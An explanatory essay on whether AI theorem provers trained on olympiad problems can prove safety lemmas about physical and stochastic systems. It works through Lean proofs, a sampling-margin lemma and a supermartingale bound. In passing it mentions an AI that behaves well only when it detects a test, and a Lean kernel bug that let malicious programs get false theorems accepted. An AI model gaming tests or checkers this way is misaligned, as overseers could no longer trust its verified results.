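# Do olympiad proving gains show that AI can prove safety lemmas about physical and stochastic models?

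## Formal provers, competition problems and the safety lemmas in question

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematical proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. AI systems now write such proofs, and developers have trained and ranked many of these systems on competition problems such as olympiad inequalities, number theory puzzles and contest algebra. Some AI safety researchers want machine-checked proofs of a rather different kind, showing that a physical or random system, such as a car in traffic, will stay within safe limits. People who have thought about it disagree on whether success on contest problems is evidence that AI can prove these other theorems, and the answer may differ from one kind of AI prover to another.

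### Lean and a two-line proof

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. A user states a theorem and supplies a proof, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows. The example below, adapted from the Lean home page, assumes that factorial 0 is defined as 1 and factorial (n + 1) as (n + 1) times factorial n.

```lean
theorem factorial_pos (n : Nat) : 0 < factorial n := by
  induction n <;> grind [factorial]
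```

The first line is the claim that the factorial of any natural number is greater than zero. The second line is the proof, which uses two tactics, commands that transform or close the current goal. The tactic `induction n` replaces the goal with two new ones: 0 < factorial 0, and 0 < factorial (n + 1) with the hypothesis 0 < factorial n. The symbol `<;>` applies the next tactic, `grind`, to both goals. `grind` is a general-purpose reasoning procedure that here unfolds the definition of factorial and closes each goal, which completes the proof.

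Tactics are complicated programs and some have bugs, but Lean's design limits the harm. According to the Lean reference manual, every tactic must produce a proof term, a fully spelled-out derivation in Lean's underlying logic, and a small core program called the kernel does nothing but check these terms. If a bug makes a tactic produce an invalid term, the kernel rejects it.

For proofs from untrusted sources, the Lean manual recommends a further tool, Comparator, which builds the proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel or an independent checker, and confirms that it proves the requested theorem. The manual lists "unaligned AI" among the reasons to use it. But in July, Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that a malicious program could use to get any theorem accepted, even by Comparator.

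No proof checker can ensure statement faithfulness, the field's term for a formal statement having the same meaning as its informal original. If someone typed a plus sign instead of the multiplication sign in the second rule for factorial, the theorem would still be true and provable, but Lean would certify a fact about the wrong function. That mistake is easy to spot, but a similar one in a formal model of how a lorry brakes on a wet road may not be.

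Most Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, the language's main shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Volunteers have built it up to nearly two million lines, by Lean's own count. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, put its contents at more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs. If Mathlib already has the relevant notion, such as continuity or a prime number, a prover can start immediately. Otherwise, someone must first write the definition and prove its basic properties. These definitions and intermediate lemmas are called the theorem's supporting theory, and much of the disagreement is about them.

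Provers are usually scored by pass@k, the share of problems for which Lean accepts at least one of k attempts. Counting only the best attempt is fair because Lean rejects the failed ones, so they only use up computing time. But a score means little without its k, because more attempts can raise it substantially. If a prover has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt at a problem, its chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%.

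### Small provers and frontier agents

The term "AI prover" covers two different kinds of system. Small provers are open models trained to write Lean proofs. Most have roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), though some are smaller. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how two such models were trained, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. The team used a model to translate mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean statements. They then had each statement translated back and discarded it if it no longer matched the original. An existing prover made two attempts at each remaining statement, and if Lean accepted either one, the statement and its proof went into the training set. The hardest tier came from competition-level sources and leaned towards number theory, combinatorics, inequalities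 and Euclidean geometry. The models trained on about 800,000 checked examples, in order of difficulty, and then went through reinforcement learning. For each problem, a model wrote eight proofs and earned a reward for every one that compiled in Lean and matched the given statement. The team removed problems that the model never solved or solved more than five times in eight.

A developer could run that loop on statements about random processes instead of contest problems, given enough such statements. But there are huge numbers of translated contest and textbook problems, and far fewer statements about the long-run behaviour of a controlled vehicle.

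Small provers also differ in how they use Lean while proving. Many write a whole proof before Lean checks it. Others, such as Kripner and Straka's prover, propose one tactic at a time and receive the remaining goals from Lean before proposing the next. That prover was also trained partly on 92,927 human proofs from Mathlib, so "trained on competition problems" describes small provers in general but fits some less well than others.

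A frontier agent is a leading general model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, that works on a proof over many turns. In *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), for example, each agent gets a folder of Lean files with a gap where the proof should go. It can read and edit the files, run pieces of Lean code, search Mathlib for existing results and compile the whole project to see the errors. It may add definitions and lemmas but may not change the target statement. When the conversation grows too long for the model's working memory, the software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues with its files intact. A single run may cost up to $200.

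A pass@1 score for an agent like this is hardly comparable with one for a small prover, since a single "attempt" by the agent can contain hundreds of failed drafts and repairs. The two groups also differ in what they have achieved. The Lean site's recent news includes AI companies' Lean formalizations of Fermat's Last Theorem and of the classification of finite simple groups, a result whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. AI can clearly prove hard theorems, but how far this ability extends, and for which systems, is still an open question.

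### Guaranteed safe AI

Interest in theorems about physical and random systems comes largely from a family of proposals that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The proposals respond to the limits of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, we can infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, and then the inference no longer holds. Testing would not work at all on a system that behaves well only when it detects a test.

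Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee instead, with three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system and its surroundings evolve, including any uncertainty about them. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence, ideally a formal proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They say the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where it cannot be exact, should err towards including too many possibilities.

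Take the car again. Let X_t be the state of the road at time step t, with the positions and speeds of everything on it, and let U be the set of states that count as a collision. Because the world model is partly random, a reasonable guarantee has the form

P(X_t ∈ U for some t ≤ T) ≤ δ,

that is, the probability of a collision within T steps is at most some small number δ. To establish a bound like this, one usually has to prove a number of smaller statements about how the state changes from step to step. Each is a proof obligation, a precise statement that must hold before the larger claim counts as established. A safety lemma is a proof obligation of this sort, one about the behaviour of a modelled physical or random system on which a safety guarantee depends. Many of them concern a supermartingale certificate, a function of the state whose expected value does not rise from step to step.

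Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write an accurate and readable model of a human being, so they suggest that the world model specify a set of things a pedestrian might do, without choosing among them. A safety lemma involving the pedestrian must then be proved for every action in the set.

Any such theorem is about the model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved for the model should hold in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of one in 100,000 and 10,000 steps, that is about 90%. I'd guess most sceptics of the programme worry more about ε than about the proofs, with some reason, but the proofs are a separate and large problem.

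The scheme is attractive because it requires people to trust so little. The AI that drives the car can remain a black box, provided that the verifier can establish the guarantee for it or for its outputs. The AI that finds the proof can also be untrustworthy. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, so people need only trust the checker, which Dalrymple and colleagues say can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, likewise allow AI to write the program and the proof, but never the proof checker. People still have to get the world model and the specification right, because the checker doesn't protect against errors in either.

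This approach would be mostly of theoretical interest if people had to write the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that proving even fairly simple properties of software currently takes highly specialised labour. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the "gargantuan effort" behind seL4, a small operating system core that people built together with formal proofs of its properties. A world with many AI systems, each changing every few months, would need such proofs far faster than specialists can write them, so both groups count on AI to do the work. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and keeps adding to a library of formal facts. Whether the approach could spread beyond a few small, expensive systems therefore depends on whether provers can handle safety lemmas, and at what price.

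### Three answers

The most optimistic answer is that proving is a general skill. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that formal verification is a search problem. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length, but a computer can recognise a correct one very quickly. Go and chess pose the same kind of problem, and machine learning has mastered both. Splitting a proof into parts makes the search much shorter. In their illustration, searching for two proofs of length n takes 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ steps, while searching for a single proof of length 2n takes 2²ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about two million steps against about a trillion. They add that people already write large programs in small pieces, each with an informal argument for why it works, and that an AI could divide its proofs in the same places.

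Tegmark and Omohundro's evidence in 2023 came from a library of general mathematics, not from olympiad scores. But if search is what matters, the subject of the theorem matters much less, and a system that gets better at finding contest proofs should also get better at finding safety proofs. They still listed verification methods for probabilistic programs among the field's challenges, with proofs that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below a stated limit.

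A more pessimistic view is that competition training teaches a narrow style. In *FormalML*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested small provers on steps from proofs in machine learning theory and found that the models ranked differently than on miniF2F, a standard set of competition-style problems. They took this as a sign of "varying degrees of overfitting" to elementary contest tasks. A model overfits when it adapts to the peculiarities of its training material and does worse on other material as a result.

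Yang and colleagues describe those peculiarities. A contest problem is short, stands alone and requires a long chain of clever reasoning. A step in the middle of a research proof may need only a brief argument, but it comes with a long list of accumulated hypotheses, most of them irrelevant, and the prover often has to find the one library lemma it needs. They suspect that models trained on contest problems overthink such steps. If so, the remedy would be different training, and rising contest scores might be very weak evidence that a model can prove safety lemmas, which look much more like the steps in a long proof.

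Arnal and colleagues identified a different difficulty when they tested nine frontier models on theorems from 24 advanced sources, ranging from algebraic geometry to probability. They concluded that success "depends less on mathematical domain than on models' ability to construct missing formal infrastructure". They describe formalization as cumulative, because before proving a theorem, one must find or build the definitions and lemmas that connect it to Mathlib. Competition problems mostly don't require this work because they use vocabulary that the library already has, so Arnal and colleagues say that success on them doesn't show whether an agent can do it.

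If they are right, a safety lemma is hard for an AI prover to the extent that its supporting theory is missing, not because random or physical systems are especially hard. The lemma should become easier once a person or a machine has written that theory down. An agent with good tools might write it unaided, but a small prover that takes a self-contained problem and answers in one attempt is in a much worse position. So Yang and colleagues could be right about the provers they tested in 2025 while Arnal and colleagues are right about the agents of 2026.

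## An olympiad inequality and two safety lemmas proved step by step

Yang and colleagues contrasted clever contest proofs with research steps that mostly need the right library lemma. The contrast sounds plausible, and small examples can partly test it, because a typical contest inequality and two simple safety lemmas all have proofs that fit on a page.

### Nesbitt's inequality

For positive real numbers a, b and c,

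a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) ≥ 3/2.

Art of Problem Solving's *Nesbitt's Inequality*, a page on a site for competition students, gives several proofs of this inequality. The two sides are equal when a = b = c.

A proof that suits a computer starts by clearing the denominators. They are all positive, so multiplying both sides by 2(a + b)(b + c)(c + a) keeps the direction of the inequality:

2[a(a + b)(c + a) + b(b + c)(a + b) + c(c + a)(b + c)] ≥ 3(a + b)(b + c)(c + a).

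Write S for the sum a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b. The left side expands to 2(a³ + b³ + c³) + 2S + 6abc and the right side to 3S + 6abc. Subtracting the right from the left leaves 2(a³ + b³ + c³) − S, which has to be at least zero. For any pair, a³ + b³ − a²b − ab² = (a + b)(a − b)², and adding this up over the three pairs gives

2(a³ + b³ + c³) − S = (a + b)(a − b)² + (b + c)(b − c)² + (c + a)(c − a)².

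Every term on the right is a positive number times a square, so the sum can't be negative.

In Lean, the inequality without denominators has a proof of one tactic:

```lean
example (a b c : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
    3 * ((a + b) * (b + c) * (c + a)) ≤
      2 * (a * (a + b) * (c + a) + b * (b + c) * (a + b)
        + c * (c + a) * (b + c)) := by
  nlinarith [mul_nonneg (add_pos ha hb).le (sq_nonneg (a - b)),
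    mul_nonneg (add_pos hb hc).le (sq_nonneg (b - c)),
    mul_nonneg (add_pos hc ha).le (sq_nonneg (c - a))]
```

The square brackets hold hints. `sq_nonneg (a - b)` is Mathlib's fact that (a − b)² ≥ 0, `add_pos ha hb` proves that a + b is positive, and `mul_nonneg` combines the two to give (a + b)(a − b)² ≥ 0.

The tactic `nlinarith` extends `linarith`, which looks for multiples of known inequalities that add up to a contradiction with the negated goal. Tang (2024) asked *How does nlinarith work?* on Lean's chat forum, and Leni Aniva answered from the source code. For every square in the input, `nlinarith` adds the fact that it is at least zero, and for every pair of inequalities it adds their product. It then does linear arithmetic, treating a term like a²b as a separate unknown. Here the hints already contain the products it needs, and adding each of them once completes the proof.

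So the hard part is finding the squares. The equality case is a good clue. If a sum of nonnegative terms is zero at a = b = c, every term must be zero there, and (a − b)² is about the simplest expression that meets this condition. A prover can also try many squares. A table of Lean proofs on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, includes the inequality a² + b² + c² + 2abc + 1 ≥ 2(ab + bc + ca) for positive numbers with abc = 1. Its proof is a single `nlinarith` call with more than half a dozen hints, including the square of a + b + c − 3, which is zero at a = b = c = 1, where the two sides are equal.

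Software can do some of this without machine learning. People have long used textbook inequalities to test automatic solvers. One such test, SMT-LIB's *ProveIneq_Mitrinovic_4_41.smt2* (2022), comes from a 1964 book of elementary inequalities. The documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes a newer tactic, `sos`, that searches for the squares itself, using a numerical solver.

The method has limits because some polynomials that are never negative, such as the Motzkin polynomial 1 − 3x²y² + x²y⁴ + x⁴y², are not sums of squares of polynomials. When Bailey (2025) asked on the Lean forum, *Can `nlinarith` prove the Motzkin polynomial positive?*, Kim Morrison thought it "pretty unlikely". Bailey's strict inequality is false, because the polynomial is 0 at x = y = 1. The textbook proof of the nonstrict version applies the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to 1, x²y⁴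 and x⁴y². The `sos` tactic can prove it too, but only with a search that needs more computation and is off by default.

### A safety margin between sensor readings

A robot's controller reads its sensors at intervals, but the robot keeps moving in between. Let p(t) be its position at time t, and let h(p) be its safety margin at position p, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus some required clearance. The robot is safe as long as h is at least zero. Suppose that three things hold:

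- |h(p) − h(q)| ≤ L‖p − q‖ for all positions p and q. The term for this is that h is L-Lipschitz, and it means that moving one metre changes the margin by at most L metres.
- ‖p(t) − p(s)‖ ≤ v|t − s| for all times s and t, so the speed never exceeds v.
- h(p(kτ)) ≥ Lvτ for every k = 0, 1, 2, …, where τ > 0 is the time between readings.

Then h(p(t)) ≥ 0 for every real t ≥ 0.

To prove it, take any t ≥ 0. The hypothesis about readings covers only the times 0, τ, 2τ and so on, so the prover has to choose one of them. Let k be t/τ rounded down to a whole number. Then kτ ≤ t < (k + 1)τ, so the last reading, at kτ, was less than τ before t. In that time, the robot has moved at most vτ, so the margin has changed by at most Lvτ. The margin was at least Lvτ at the reading, so it's still at least zero at t.

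With L = 1, v = 10 m/s and τ = 0.01 s, the required margin is 0.1 m. With a reading every 0.1 s instead, the margin would be 1 m.

The hypothesis is about every whole number k and the conclusion is about every real number t. The only idea in the proof is how to choose a suitable k for a given t, and a different choice gives a different theorem. If k is t/τ rounded to the nearest whole number, the reading at kτ is at most τ/2 before or after t, so a margin of 0.05 m at every reading is enough. That version is fine for checking a log after the drive. But a controller deciding whether to brake can't rely on a reading it hasn't taken yet, so it needs the full 0.1 m.

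The assumptions also need proofs. If h is the distance to a set of obstacles minus a constant, the triangle inequality gives L = 1. The speed limit has to come from the world model, usually as a bound on the derivative of p, which the mean value inequality turns into a bound on distance travelled. It's also easy to state the wrong lemma. If the obstacle is another robot approaching at 10 m/s, the margin can shrink at 20 m/s, so each reading must be at least 0.2 m. Lean would still accept the proof with v = 10, because the mistake is in the model.

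### A noisy system over a hundred steps

Now let x(t) be a vehicle's deviation from its planned path at step t, starting at x(0) = 0. At each step the controller removes a tenth of the deviation and a random disturbance w(t) is added:

x(t + 1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t).

The disturbances are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 0.01. The claim is that |x(t)| reaches 5 within 100 steps with probability at most 0.04.

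The proof uses a supermartingale certificate,

M(t) = x(t)² + 0.01(100 − t).

The square is large when the vehicle is far from its path in either direction. The other term allows for future noise, adding 0.01 for each remaining step.

Suppose that the deviation at step t is some fixed number x. At the next step, the expected square is

E[(0.9x + w)²] = 0.81x² + 1.8x·E[w] + E[w²] = 0.81x² + 0.01.

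The cross term vanishes because w has mean 0. The allowance falls by 0.01, which cancels the 0.01 that the noise adds. So the expected value of M at the next step is 0.81x² + 0.01(100 − t), which is 0.19x² less than its current value. M therefore doesn't rise on average, and it is never negative up to t = 100.

At the start, M is 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1. If |x| reaches 5, then M is at least 25. The last step uses Ville's inequality, a maximal inequality (a bound on how high a process ever gets). De la Pena and Klass (2026) give it in the form needed here in *The Exact Ville Identity*: the probability that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at 1 ever reaches a level b > 1 is at most 1/b. For b = 25, this bound is 0.04.

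Ville's inequality has a short proof. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026), a paper on neural data, treats the process as a gambler's wealth and freezes it at the moment it crosses the level. Let N be the first time M reaches 25, and let Z(t) equal M(t) until then and M(N) forever after. The expected value of Z can't rise either. After time N, Z doesn't change at all, and before N it moves exactly as M does. Whether the freeze has already happened depends only on the past, so it gives no information about the next disturbance. Hence E[Z(100)] ≤ Z(0) = 1. If M reaches 25 within the 100 steps, Z(100) is at least 25, and otherwise it is at least 0, so

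25 · P(M reaches 25 by step 100) ≤ E[Z(100)] ≤ 1.

*Bits per Spike* leaves it to the reader to show that the frozen process is still a supermartingale. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, instead uses the optional stopping theorem, under which stopping a supermartingale at a random but bounded time can't raise its expected value. A Lean proof would have to include the step that *Bits per Spike* leaves to the reader.

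If the noise is normally distributed, the true probability is far below the 4% bound, at less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, because the standard deviation of x(t) never exceeds 0.23. But the lemma assumes only a mean and a variance, and for some noise that fits, 4% is nearly exact. Suppose w(t) is +5 or −5 with a combined probability of 0.0004 and is otherwise 0. Its variance is 25 × 0.0004 = 0.01, as required. The deviation stays at 0 until the first jump, which takes it straight to 5 or −5, so the probability of reaching 5 within 100 steps is 1 − 0.9996¹⁰⁰, or about 3.9%. Ramdas (2018), in *Proof of Ville's inequality*, explains the remaining gap between 3.9% and 4%. M jumps past 25 and lands at about 25.5 on average, and 1/25.5 is about 3.9%.

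The certificate also gives a tighter bound than a more obvious method, which is to use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability that |x(t)| is at least 5 at each step, then add up the hundred results. That total is about 20%, five times the certificate's bound.

### From each fixed state to the random state

The proof so far has a gap. The calculation fixed a number x and averaged over w. But the deviation at step t is itself random, and the definition of a supermartingale concerns the expected value of M(t + 1) given everything that has happened so far. Most textbooks move from the average at fixed x to this conditional expectation without comment.

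Published rules for certificates also usually state the condition for each fixed state. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, use a nonnegative function V that is at least 1 outside the safe set and whose expected next value from each safe state s is at most V(s). The probability of ever leaving the safe set is then at most the average initial value of V. Dividing M by 25 gives such a function if the state includes the time and the process halts at step 100. Wang, Li and Yuan (2026), in *ProofLoom*, ran into the same gap when their AI system formalized an optimization algorithm.

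This is a real gap, because the fixed-state calculation can be right while the conclusion is wrong. Suppose a single coin toss sets all the noise, so that w(t) is 0.1 at every step or −0.1 at every step, like a sensor with a constant bias of unknown sign. Each w(t) still has mean 0 and variance 0.01, and the expected value of (0.9x + w)² is still 0.81x² + 0.01 for every fixed x, but the noise now pushes x in the same direction at every step. After 20 steps, |x| is about 0.88 and M has risen from 1 to about 1.57, whichever way the coin fell.

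The probability bound also fails. Over 20 steps, the same certificate (with 20 in place of 100) gives at most a 0.8% probability that the deviation reaches 5. If w instead keeps the same value at every step, and that value is ±0.57 with a combined probability of about 3.1% and 0 otherwise, its variance is still 0.01. The deviation then reaches 5 about 3.1% of the time.

What rules this out is independence. Write F for the past, meaning the collection of events that the disturbances before step t determine. The conditional expectation E[Y | F] is the average of Y given the past. Formally, it is a random variable that depends only on the past and satisfies

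E[1_A · E[Y | F]] = E[1_A · Y] for every event A in F,

where 1_A is 1 if A happens and 0 if it doesn't. The missing lemma is then as follows.

Let X depend only on the past F, let W be independent of F, and let f(x, w) be a measurable function with E|f(X, W)| < ∞. For each fixed x, let g(x) = E[f(x, W)]. Then E[f(X, W) | F] = g(X) with probability 1.

For the proof, take any event A in F. Both X and 1_A depend only on the past, so the pair (X, 1_A) is independent of W, and the joint distribution of the pair and W is the product of their separate distributions. By Fubini's theorem, one may then average over W first while holding the pair fixed. With X fixed at x, averaging 1_A · f(x, W) over W gives 1_A · g(x). Averaging over the pair as well gives

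E[1_A · f(X, W)] = E[1_A · g(X)].

This holds for every A in F, and g(X) depends only on the past, so g(X) meets the definition of the conditional expectation. Any two random variables that meet that definition are equal with probability 1, which proves the lemma.

To apply the lemma here, we set X = x(t), W = w(t) and f(x, w) = (0.9x + w)² + 0.01(99 − t). The fixed-state calculation gives g(x) = 0.81x² + 0.01(100 − t), and by the lemma we can replace x with the random x(t). So the expected value of M(t + 1) given the past is at most M(t), with probability 1. The lemma doesn't apply to the coin-toss example because w(t) is not independent of the past there.

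### What Mathlib supplies

A Lean proof has to make all of this explicit. Much of the supporting theory is there already. Mathlib has the definitions of martingales and stopping times, as *Formalization of a Brownian motion and of stochastic integrals in Lean* notes before building on them. Degenne (2025), in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, describes some 10,000 lines of code about kernels alone. (A Markov kernel is a function that assigns a probability distribution to each state, as a random transition does.) The obligations for the noisy system are these:

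- Measurability. Each x(t) must be a measurable function of the disturbances before step t. It starts as a constant and each step does only arithmetic, so induction proves it, with lemmas that Mathlib has.
- Integrability. The expected value of x(t)² must be finite. This is another induction, using (0.9x + w)² ≤ 2(0.9x)² + 2w² and the finite variance of w.
- Independence from the past. The hypothesis is that the disturbances form an independent family, but the proof needs w(t) to be independent of all the earlier ones taken together. Mathlib's lemma on *two tuples indexed by disjoint subsets of an independent family* gives this.
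- The vanishing cross term. The expected value of 1.8x(t)w(t) given the past must be 0. With Mathlib's *pull-out property of the conditional expectation*, the prover can move x(t) outside, provided that x(t)w(t) is integrable, which follows from |xw| ≤ (x² + w²)/2. What remains is the expected value of w(t) given the past, and by a theorem in *Probabilistic properties of the conditional expectation*, independence makes that equal to its ordinary mean, 0.
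- The supermartingale property. The definition in Mathlib's *Martingales* requires the inequality between any two times i ≤ j, not only between one step and the next, so the one-step result needs a further induction.
- The maximal inequality and the conversions between number types, which take more explaining.

The cross-term argument avoids the general lemma about random states because M is a polynomial, so the prover can expand the square and treat the terms separately. A neural network certificate, for example, can't be expanded this way. For the general case, Mathlib's *Regular conditional probability distribution* has a theorem close to the lemma, which rewrites the expected value of f(X, Y) given X as an integral of f(X, y) over the conditional distribution of Y. The prover must still show that independence makes this conditional distribution the same for every value of X, and Mathlib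 has a uniqueness lemma that helps with this step. Here X should be the whole list of past disturbances, since conditioning on x(t) alone would leave out the rest of the history. Alternatively, the prover can follow the proof above directly, starting from the characterization by events in the Lean community's *Conditional expectation*.

Degenne also warns that people writing these proofs in code can easily confuse one collection of events with another. The proofs involve several such collections on the same space, and a function may be measurable with respect to one but not another. Lean will reject the mistake, but the prover then has to work out what went wrong.

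Searching Mathlib by name for the maximal inequality turns up the wrong theorem. In its 2025 documentation, *Optional stopping theorem (fair game theorem)* includes a theorem called `maximal_ineq`, but it is about nonnegative submartingales, processes whose expected value doesn't fall. M's expected value doesn't rise, and flipping its sign makes it a submartingale that is no longer nonnegative. The optional stopping theorem in the same file does work. Applying it to −M, with time 0 as the earlier stopping time and the smaller of N and 100 as the later one, shows that the expected value of M at the later time is at most 1. The rest of the argument is unchanged. A prover therefore has to understand the proof of Ville's inequality, not just know its name, and can then probably finish in a few lines.

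Number types cause a more routine problem. The deviation is a real number and the time is a natural number, while Lean's measures take values from 0 to infinity, with infinity included. The threshold in `maximal_ineq` has yet another type, the nonnegative reals. Lean treats the real number 25 and the nonnegative real 25 as different objects, so a proof that uses both needs lemmas to convert between them.

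Some of these conversions can change the meaning of a statement. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 100 − 101 is 0. If someone computes 100 − t in the natural numbers and then converts it to a real number, the allowance stays at 0 after step 100. M is then x², which rises on average whenever x is close to 0, so the claim that M is a supermartingale at all times is false. If the subtraction takes place in the real numbers, the claim is true, but M can become negative after step 100. This doesn't affect the optional stopping argument, which uses M only up to step 100.

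Expected values have a similar quirk, because Lean gives every function an integral and sets it to zero when the true integral doesn't exist. Mathlib's change *remove integrability assumption in indep_fun.integral_mul* uses this convention to drop a hypothesis from a theorem about products of independent variables. The convention also makes "w has mean 0" true in Lean when w has a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. The variance hypothesis happens to exclude this case because it requires an integral to equal 0.01, and Lean would set that integral to zero if it didn't exist.

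Finally, the theorem assumes a sequence of independent disturbances on some probability space. If no such sequence existed, the theorem would be vacuously true and therefore useless. Before proving that two learning algorithms converge, Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, had to construct a space of infinite random paths using a general existence theorem from Mathlib. Zhang knew of no earlier work on reinforcement learning theory that had worked through all the measurability and integrability details, so the published proofs that an AI learns from mostly leave them out.

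### The skills compared

| Skill | Nesbitt's inequality | Margin between readings | Noisy system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing an expression | The three squares | None | x² plus a falling allowance |
| Algebra | Expanding and regrouping cubics | One line | Expanding one square |
| Choosing a time | None | The last reading before t | The first time M reaches 25 |
| Finding library results | Basic facts about signs | Rounding and distance | Independence, conditional expectation, optional stopping |
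| Side conditions | Positive denominators | τ > 0 and a speed bound | Measurability, integrability, equality with probability 1 |
| Converting number types | None | Natural to real | Natural, real, and values from 0 to infinity |
| Stating the theorem correctly | Easy | Which speed, and which margin | What "independent" covers, and for how long |

The supposed contrast partly holds. The noisy system needs far more library results and side conditions than Nesbitt's inequality, and a model can practise on thousands of contest inequalities without ever proving that something is measurable. But the margin lemma doesn't fit the contrast well, because it takes little invention and little library theory. People are more likely to get its statement wrong than its proof.

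The proof for the noisy system also took invention, because somebody had to think of x². That choice looks obvious only in hindsight, since |x| is just as natural and gives a worthless bound. The expected size of w can be as large as 0.1, so a certificate built on |x| needs an allowance of 0.1 per step. It therefore starts at 10, and the resulting bound on the probability of reaching 5 is 10/5 = 2. Other systems need stranger functions. For a random walk that goes up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49, Abate and colleagues bound the chance of reaching a level y from x with (1 − (49/51)ˣ)/(1 − (49/51)ʸ), which few people would guess from the description of the walk. Choosing such a function is a lot like choosing the squares for Nesbitt's inequality. A good choice is easy to check but hard to find, although software can search for squares and for certificates of a given form.

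Contest proofs can also be long and routine. RedPig (2024), in *Struggle in writing LEAN proof for Nesbitt's Inequality*, brought a complete informal proof to the Lean forum. It adds 1 to each fraction, factors out a + b + c and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. RedPig understood every step but couldn't express the simple transformations in Lean. Daniel Weber supplied a working proof of about twenty lines, most of them bookkeeping. The proof rewrites b + c as the square of its own square root, arranges the three numbers as a list so that the library's version of Cauchy–Schwarz applies, and checks repeatedly that nothing divides by zero. Julian Berman also tried to help, but couldn't work out how to use the library's lemma and left a gap at the last step. Difficulties expected in research proofs arose in a famous contest inequality because of the route RedPig chose.

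The balance within a safety proof can shift as well. The lemma about random states and the maximal inequality have nothing to do with this particular vehicle. Someone has to prove them once, and they then serve every system of the same type. With both in the library, a new system that fits their assumptions leaves mainly the condition at each fixed state. Here that is

0.81x² + 0.01 + 0.01(99 − t) ≤ x² + 0.01(100 − t),

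which `nlinarith` can close with the single hint that x² ≥ 0. That is easier than Nesbitt's inequality and of much the same kind. It fits what Arnal and colleagues found about missing infrastructure, and it means that a prover trained on contests could be nearly useless for this lemma today and quite good at it once the library has grown. With six state variables and a certificate of degree four, the condition could become far harder than anything in a contest, and finding the right squares would then be most of the work.

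## The proof work found in existing safety certificates

Engineers and computer scientists have been certifying models of pendulums, robots and vehicles for years, mostly without AI provers and often without a proof assistant. Their certificates show what proofs about physical and random systems involve in practice. Success on a benchmark is evidence that AI is ready to write such proofs only if the benchmark's problems resemble this work.

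### Proposing a function and checking it

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) divides the method into a proof rule and a certificate. The proof rule is a theorem that the system meets its specification if a function with certain properties exists. The certificate is that function. For systems without randomness, the classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, which behaves like stored energy. It is lowest at the resting point and falls along every path, so the system settles there. A barrier certificate marks a boundary that the system can't cross. Supermartingale certificates serve similar purposes for random systems.

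People used to construct these functions by hand, often starting from the physical energy of the system. Now a program usually proposes one, either by solving for the coefficients of a polynomial or by training a neural network on sampled states. A verifier then searches for states where the required conditions fail. If it finds any, the program trains on them and proposes another function.

Reinforcement learning may offer an even easier way to propose certificates, because a system trained this way often learns a value function, an estimate of the future reward from each state. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) proved that with a suitable reward, a constant minus the value function is a valid certificate, provided that the controller meets the specification with probability 1 and reaches the rewarded states quickly enough on average.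 The theorem covers continuous state spaces, but their experiments used only a finite grid world.

No search for a certificate can succeed on every system. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every system in a fairly simple class of differential equations, whether all paths settle at the origin. The proof is formalized in Lean.

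### A noisy pendulum

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) certified neural network controllers for several small systems, including a pendulum with random disturbances. The pendulum's state consists of two numbers. The specification is that, from any permitted starting state, the pendulum reaches a target region before any unsafe state with probability at least 0.999999.

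The certificate for this claim is a nonnegative function V of the state with three properties:

- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − 0.999999), or one million, at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is below one million, its expected value at the next step is lower by at least some fixed ε > 0.

As with the vehicle's certificate in the last section, V would have to rise from 1 to a million before anything went wrong, and a nonnegative supermartingale does that with probability at most one in a million. The fixed decrease ε also prevents the pendulum from wandering forever, because V would eventually have to become negative.

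The third property concerns infinitely many states, so the verifier divides the state space into cells and does its calculation at the centre of each one. Suppose that every state in a cell is within distance τ of the centre c, and let V_low be a lower bound on V in that cell. The verifier requires

E[V(next state from c)] < V_low − τK, where K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1).

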